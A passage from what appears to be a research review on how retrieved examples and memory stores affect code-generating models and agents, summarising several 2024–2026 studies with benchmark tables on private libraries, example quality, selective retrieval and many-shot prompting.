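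1. A model reads each past attempt, whether it succeeded or failed, and writes one lesson about the overall approach and several about details of the code.
2. It combines the most useful lessons into a general guide, keeping any formulas and short pieces of code that they need. A second review checks the guide against the original attempts.
3. When a new task arrives, the agent receives the whole guide and the approach lessons from the five most similar past tasks.
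4. While the agent works, the system searches again after it writes or runs code. It compares the agent's latest message, code and output with past lessons, programs and errors, and finds up to four candidates.
5. A model acting as a gate picks at most one candidate and adds a short note about what to check. It can also decide that none is worth showing.

MUSE beat all nine rival memory systems on every benchmark. Its lead over the best rival ranged from 4.4 points on equations to 13.1 on KernelBenchX. On SWE-bench Science, the 4.8-point lead amounted to only four tasks.

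The guide, which is the same in every prompt and needs no search, provided about four fifths of the improvement on equations, raising the success rate from 44.8% to 82.7%. Adding the approach lessons raised it to 89.4%, and adding the lessons retrieved during the work raised it to 92.2%. But a model had to study 194 past attempts to write the guide, and the guide can be long, with a suggested limit of 80,000 tokens.

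The gate mattered more on other benchmarks. Without it, the system always showed the agent the most similar record, and success fell from 79.5% to 66.4% on KernelBenchX and from 40.5% to 32.1% on SWE-bench Science. Kim and colleagues gained nothing from having a model choose among records, but their model chose once, before the work began, whereas MUSE's gate has access to the code the agent has just written.

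Searching at that point helped in one kernel task. The agent had calculated a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, which can lose precision when the two numbers are nearly equal. The first search had missed a past task with a safer method because that task ranked only 13th by similarity to the current one. The new search used the agent's code and found it. The agent switched methods, and its kernel passed the tests and ran 1.9 times as fast as the reference version.

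Detailed lessons also transferred between the two kernel benchmarks. With a store built from KernelBenchX, the agent solved 62.1% of KernelGenBench-MS tasks, compared with 44.3% without records and 66.4% with a store built from the same benchmark as the tasks. The general guide alone gave 53.6%, and adding approach lessons raised that only to 54.3%. The other 7.8 points came from lessons about details of the code, which the agent retrieved as it worked. So specific records can help on a different benchmark when both involve the same kind of programming.

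Jin and colleagues did not test MUSE's lessons without the attached code, so its scores do not show how much the code contributes. One of their examples suggests why the code could matter. A past attempt at converting numbers to a compact 8-bit format had failed, but its record described another method that would work. The agent used that method and passed all 32 tests, while the agent without records passed none. The agent might have copied the mistake if it had seen only the failed code, but without that code it could not have checked the lesson against what happened.

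## Do recent, stronger models still gain from retrieved examples?

Recent, stronger models still gain from retrieved examples when the task involves something they have not learned, such as a company's own software library. On ordinary Python problems they gain little, and adding an example to every request can make them perform worse.

One hypothesis is that gains shrink as models improve, because training teaches them more of the common APIs. This would fit the 2023 results, in which GPT-4 usually gained less than GPT-3.5. Another hypothesis is that gains persist wherever the knowledge needed is private, very new or specific to one project. Both can be true, in which case a stronger model should gain less than a weaker one on a popular library, but about as much on an unfamiliar one.

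None of the studies cited here tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models of late 2026. The newest models with a direct comparison are smaller or cheaper ones, such as GPT-5-mini, GLM-5.3-flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so most of the evidence on model strength comes from comparing older models with one another.

### Libraries that the models hardly knew

*Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on two libraries released in 2024, as stand-ins for a company's private code. There were 169 tasks for ndonnx, which handles arrays of numbers, and 187 for numba-cuda, which runs Python on graphics processors. A program had to pass every test for its task to count as correct.

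Even with the documentation for every function it needed, GLM-4-Plus, a large Chinese model, failed more than 40% of the tasks for each library. The documentation raised its score from 34.91% to 56.21% on ndonnx, but only from 52.41% to 56.68% on numba-cuda. A typical mistake was to call Python's built-in `len()` on an ndonnx array, which doesn't support it.

Their system, MemCoder, adds three kinds of record to the documentation:

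- for each function, the latest working program that used it and a note on past mistakes
- for each pair of functions that work together, a piece of code that connects them
- for each past task, the request with its working program, or with a note on what went wrong if the model failed.

The last kind is close to a query–code pair. To choose among past tasks, the system finds those with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the new request, and ranks them by

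score = similarity × (passes + 1) / (passes + faults + 2)

Here, passes and faults are the numbers of successful and failed programs that the model wrote with that record in the prompt. The two best records go into the next prompt. Suppose the search finds three:

| Stored task | Similarity | Passes | Faults | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 × 1/2 = 0.475 |
| B | 0.85 | 7 | 1 | 0.85 × 8/10 = 0.680 |
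| C | 0.92 | 2 | 6 | 0.92 × 3/10 = 0.276 |

The system picks B and A. The added 1 and 2 give a new record a neutral factor of one half and prevent a single success from producing a perfect score. Since all candidates have similarities between 0.8 and 1, similarity can make one score at most 25% higher than another. A record's history can matter much more, so it largely decides the ranking.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on a single attempt, first with retrieved documentation alone and then with MemCoder's records added.

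| Model | ndonnx | numba-cuda |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.48 → 34.50 | 6.31 → 45.99 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25.50 → 44.79 | 11.02 → 27.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 25.21 → 41.78 | 23.16 → 32.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.36 → 49.70 | 49.73 → 68.45 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 26.63 → 52.66 | 54.55 → 71.12 |

Li, Chen and colleagues also repeated the test with two more advanced ways of searching the documentation. Across all three search methods and both libraries, the gain averaged 17.5 points for the three small models and 19.8 points for the two larger ones. The gain did not shrink with model strength on these libraries.

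However, the larger model benefited from different records. The researchers removed one kind of record at a time:

| Records in the prompt | Llama, ndonnx | Llama, numba-cuda | GLM, ndonnx | GLM, numba-cuda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 34.50 | 45.99 | 52.66 | 71.12 |
| No single functions | 26.75 | 40.11 | 41.42 | 53.48 |
| No pairs of functions | 33.31 | 42.99 | 47.34 | 54.55 |
| No past tasks | 20.65 | 15.88 | 47.34 | 68.45 |

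Without solved past tasks as examples, Llama lost 14 and 30 points, while GLM-4-Plus lost only 5 and 3. GLM-4-Plus lost much more without the records for single functions, apparently because it could work out how to solve a task by itself but still needed information on how each function behaved. Whole solved examples may therefore matter less for stronger models even on unfamiliar code, although only two models were tested. The study did not compare its score with plain similarity, so the score's own contribution is unknown.

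Simply retrieving similar attempts worked less well. ReMem, a rival system, showed the model the four most similar past tasks, along with the model's earlier outputs and their results. This raised Qwen3-32B's scores by about 5 points on each library but lowered GLM-4-Plus's scores by 5 to 6 points.

MemCoder also had reliable feedback, because it used the benchmark's own tests to check whether each program worked. Even so, the researchers reviewed 150 updates that Qwen3-32B made to the records and found only 80.8% accurate.

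*DomAgent* (Wang, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on both private and public code. When the model wrote programs to read and set signals in Volvo trucks, such as those for energy use and visibility, retrieval raised its success rate from 71.22% to 98.04%. On problems that use public data-science libraries, retrieval raised it from 51.0% to 58.6%. The two hypotheses together predict this difference in gains, but the tasks differed in more than familiarity, and the system retrieved facts about the software as well as code examples.

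### What makes an API example useful?

Retrieved examples can suit the task but still vary in quality. *Example Quality Matters* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this variation using two popular Python libraries, pandas and NumPy, with the libraries and their functions renamed. In the renamed pandas, for example, a DataFrame became a KnowledgeFrame. Renaming meant that the models could no longer rely on memorised names, while the researchers could still draw on plenty of existing code. The functions they showed the model always included the ones it needed.

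Moderately complex examples worked best. GPT-3.5 and CodeGeeX4, an open coding model, scored 7 to 15 points higher with examples that called at least three different functions than with examples that called only one. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Scores were 2 to 5 points lower with examples that called more than six functions than with those that called five or six. An example with several calls shows how one function's output feeds into the next, which single-function examples in a manual don't show.

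Comments in the code raised GPT-3.5's single-attempt score by 3 to 4 points with simple examples, but by about 1 point or not at all with complex ones. Rewriting examples in a clearer, step-by-step style raised GPT-3.5's score by 2 to 4 points but lowered CodeGeeX4's by about 1.

Errors mattered much more. The researchers put different kinds of mistake into correct examples and measured the percentage of tasks solved on a single attempt:

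| Examples | GPT-3.5, pandas | GPT-3.5, NumPy | CodeGeeX4, pandas | CodeGeeX4, NumPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47.7 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| Syntax errors | 45.5 | 42.3 | 40.3 | 35.6 |
| Inconsistent names | 42.8 | 41.6 | 38.6 | 36.6 |
| Functions that don't exist | 39.7 | 35.6 | 34.7 | 31.7 |
| Wrong parameters | 32.4 | 21.4 | 24.7 | 29.7 |
| No documentation or examples | 28.4 | 25.4 | 28.5 | 29.3 |

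A missing bracket in an example did little harm, probably because the models had learned enough Python to correct it. They had not learned the disguised functions, so they could not detect a wrong parameter. In two of the four columns, examples with wrong parameters were worse than no examples. Storing only programs that run would remove the syntax errors, but some programs with wrong parameters still run.

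Li, Sun and colleagues then used a language model to combine simple examples from the documentation into more complex ones. They kept the combined examples that ran without errors and called at least three functions, and had the model add comments to them. The next table shows single-attempt scores with no help, with ordinary documentation and with the improved examples. TorchData is a public Python library that came out after GPT-3.5's training, and Ring and Pony are programming languages with little public code.

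| Code | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised pandas | 28.4, 35.9, 39.6 | 21.1, 33.2, 30.6 | 34.3, 47.0, 49.2 |
| Disguised NumPy | 25.4, 30.9, 41.2 | 25.7, 34.7, 33.6 | 51.3, 64.2, 67.0 |
| TorchData | 47.7, 52.5, 56.2 | 48.0, 54.5, 55.2 | 52.6, 51.0, 50.0 |
| Ring | 3.7, 8.4, 10.6 | 7.2, 12.9, 18.5 | 7.5, 16.7, 20.3 |
| Pony | 1.8, 2.7, 5.4 | 3.9, 7.3, 13.2 | 6.2, 9.6, 13.7 |

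On Ring and Pony, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gained more than GPT-3.5, both in total and from the improved examples alone, perhaps because a stronger model learns more from an example of an unfamiliar language. On TorchData, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with help than without it. R1 is the newest of the three models and may already have learned the library from public code. On both disguised libraries, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the improved examples than with ordinary documentation.

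### Working on a real software project

A large software project has its own history and conventions, even when its code is public. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent does better on a task after working on earlier tasks in the same project. It uses 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, mostly bugs in well-known Python software, and 2,987 earlier changes to the same projects. Engineers checked how useful each earlier change would be for the later task.

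The agent first worked through the earlier tasks in order while a memory system built a store from its attempts. The researchers then froze the store, and the agent tried the later task three times. The agent ran in Anthropic's Claude Code but used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its model, so the results do not show how a Claude model would do. The researchers blocked websites where the agent could find the published fixes. Without memory, the agent had solved 93% of the tasks with open web access and 73% with those sites blocked.

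They divided the tasks by how the agent did without memory. The agent had failed 133 tasks in at least two of three early runs, and they also sampled 50 of the 211 that it usually solved. Each task came with three versions of the project's history: 3 to 10 related tasks, the same tasks mixed with unrelated ones, or a longer history of 13 to 35 tasks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed the tests. The five memory systems were A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS, Supermemory and Claude-Mem. "Full records" means that the prompt contained every earlier attempt in full.

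| Tasks | What the agent had | Related | With unrelated | Long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually failed | Nothing | 35.3 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| Usually failed | Memory systems, average | 39.9 | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| Usually failed | Claude-Mem | 41.6 | 40.1 | 42.6 |
| Usually failed | Full records | 39.1 | 37.3 | 39.6 |
| Usually solved | Nothing | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Usually solved | Memory systems, average | 94.9 | 93.5 | 93.3 |
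| Usually solved | Claude-Mem | 94.0 | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| Usually solved | Full records | 97.3 | 92.7 | 90.0 |

Memory helped on the hard tasks, but with the two noisier histories it slightly lowered the average on tasks the agent could already do. If the 50 sampled tasks are typical, the average memory system would raise the success rate over all 344 tasks by about 2 points with related history and about 1 point with the other two histories. MemOS, the weakest of the five systems on the hard tasks, gained nothing on them with a long history.

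These small net gains combine larger gains and losses. On the hard tasks, each memory system added 10 to 13 points through new successes and lost 5 to 10 points through new failures. Some of this is chance, but Chen and colleagues also read the failed attempts on 76 tasks that the agent had always solved without memory. In 115 of these attempts, about 3% of all attempts with memory on these tasks, the stored information had visibly led to the faulty change. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program, sometimes after finding the right file.

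The memory systems had little effect on the work each task required, not counting the work of filling the store. On the hard tasks, the agent averaged 166 to 190 steps with them and 185 without. With full records, it averaged 113 to 142 steps because it did less searching and reading of its own, but it processed 16 to 33 million input tokens per task, compared with about 6 million with a memory system.

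*Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on SWE-bench Verified from records that developers had written. Its system is also called MemCoder but is unrelated to the one for private libraries. It searches the project's commits (saved changes with a short description) from before the bug report. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 68.4% of the 500 tasks without this history and 73.0% with the original commits. It solved 76.4% when a language model had rewritten each commit as a problem, a cause and a solution, and 77.8% when a helper also used the rewritten commits to write tests.

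One likely reason for the larger gain is that most commits contain fixes that developers had accepted, whereas the stores in MemDev-Bench came from the agent's own attempts, including failures. Deng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which solved 78.8% with the full system. They did not run it in the same set-up without the history, so its gain from the history is unknown.

### When the model already knows how

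Short, self-contained Python problems are the opposite case, since models see many similar ones in training. *Does Few-Shot Learning Help LLM Performance in Code Synthesis?* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studied such problems with small, now-outdated models. Its examples were sample inputs and outputs for the function the model had to write, rather than solved problems. One such example is that factorising 1,000 gives 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5.

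Choosing these samples well raised the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama by 5 to 6 points. A typical sample hardly changed how likely the model was to write the correct code, but the best one made it much more likely. For example, the factors of 1,000 were informative because they showed that repeated factors should appear in the list, while the factors of 83, a prime number, showed almost nothing. So even on familiar problems, an example can help if it clarifies the request.

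A retrieved solution to a different problem is riskier. *SRACG* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for the first non-repeating character in a text. The model wrote a correct program without an example, but after seeing a program that finds the first repeating character, it copied that approach and got the answer wrong.

Their system therefore checks whether the model needs help before it retrieves anything:

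1. The model writes 100 programs for the request and a set of 100 tests.
2. The system runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
3. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass. The highest result is the model's confidence score for that request.
4. It ranks all the requests by this score and retrieves an example only for the lowest third.

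With ten programs and ten tests, a request where seven programs pass the same nine tests would score 7 × 9 = 63. If another request's largest result came from three programs that pass the same four tests, it would score 12 and be more likely to get an example. The idea is that a model that knows how to solve a problem will keep writing programs that behave alike. But the model also writes the tests, so wrong programs can score high if it misreads the request the same way each time.

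For the uncertain requests, the system looks for an example that matches the request and resembles how the model would usually write the program. It adds a description of the example's steps so the model can follow the reasoning instead of copying superficial features of the code. The table shows single-attempt success rates on HumanEval+, a standard set of short Python problems.

| Method | GPT-3.5-Turbo | DeepSeek-V3 |
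|---|---|---|
| No examples | 59.82 | 82.80 |
| Nearest example for every request | 56.21 | 80.22 |
| Full system, but with examples for every request | 62.37 | 82.11 |
| Full system | 66.88 | 85.97 |

Ordinary retrieval made both models worse. The full system beat ordinary retrieval by 10.7 points with GPT-3.5 and 5.8 with DeepSeek-V3, partly because it used better examples. Deciding whether to retrieve added 4.5 points on its own for GPT-3.5 and 3.9 for DeepSeek-V3, as the last two rows show. When every request got one of the better examples, GPT-3.5 still gained 2.6 points over no examples, while the stronger DeepSeek-V3 lost 0.7.

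Selective retrieval improved all seven models that Wang, Ma and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B. Stronger models did not always gain less. On MBPP+, another set of basic Python problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored highest without examples and also gained the most, rising from 78.03% to 83.65%.

The confidence check often selects problems that the model can already solve reliably. This was true of 21 of the 54 HumanEval+ problems it selected for GPT-3.5, and 30 of the 54 for Qwen-Turbo. Adding examples broke only three of these for GPT-3.5 and two for Qwen-Turbo, while fixing 25 and 17 of the other problems.

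In a live service, the check would also take far more compute than adding one example to the prompt, because it requires writing 100 programs and 100 tests for each request. The system would also retrieve for a third of the requests even if the model could handle nearly all of them without examples. A service that receives requests one at a time would need a fixed cut-off instead, perhaps based on scores from earlier requests.

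### Can a long prompt replace the search?

A million-token context window has room for thousands of examples, so a system with a modest store could put all of them in the prompt. *Refract ICL* (2025) examines whether choosing examples still matters in that case, and the answer seems to depend on the task.

*Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B with 128 and 1,024 examples. On SMCalFlow, where the model writes programs for calendars and similar services, it scored 38.23% with 128 random examples and 52.67% with 1,024. Selecting the 128 examples carefully added only 1.93 points, compared with 14.44 from increasing the number of random examples. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 61.57% with 128 random examples to 55.08% with 1,024, while 128 carefully selected examples gave 77.29%.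 Careful selection still helped with 1,024 examples, though usually less.

*When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* (2025) found that when models translated code between programming languages, the translated programs worked most often with 5 to 25 examples in the prompt and less often with hundreds. A prompt with 625 examples contained about 555,000 tokens and cost $1.25 to $1.68. Models already know the common programming languages well, so they may learn little from more than a few examples.

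MemDev-Bench also suggests that including full records of past attempts can hurt when some of them are unrelated to the task. On tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually solved, putting every earlier attempt into the prompt gave the best result in the table (97.3%) when all of them were related, but the worst (90.0%) when the history was long and included unrelated work. The model had room for all the text, but it did not reliably ignore what didn't apply.

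*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes combining a large block of random examples, which stays the same for every request, with a few examples chosen by similarity. In prompts this long, random examples work nearly as well as similar ones, and the system can process the fixed block once and reuse the result, so each request needs much less computation. For a private library, the fixed block could show the common functions, and retrieval could supply the unusual ones.

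### Examples in tool definitions

Developers of current models also recommend examples, though in a simpler form. In *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), Anthropic announced a way to attach sample calls to a tool's definition. For a tool that creates support tickets, one sample fills in the title, labels and the ID of the person reporting the problem, while another gives only a title. The samples show the ID format and when to leave fields out, which a formal list of parameters does not make clear.

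In Anthropic's internal tests, such examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. The company expects less benefit for tools with a single simple parameter or for standard formats that models already know, such as email addresses. The examples are the same for every request, so none of this gain comes from retrieval.

Anthropic's advice has shifted accordingly. In mid-2025, its guide for developers said examples were less important than a clear and complete description of the tool. The 2026 guide, *Define tools*, still puts descriptions first but tells developers to consider adding examples for tools with complex or format-sensitive inputs.
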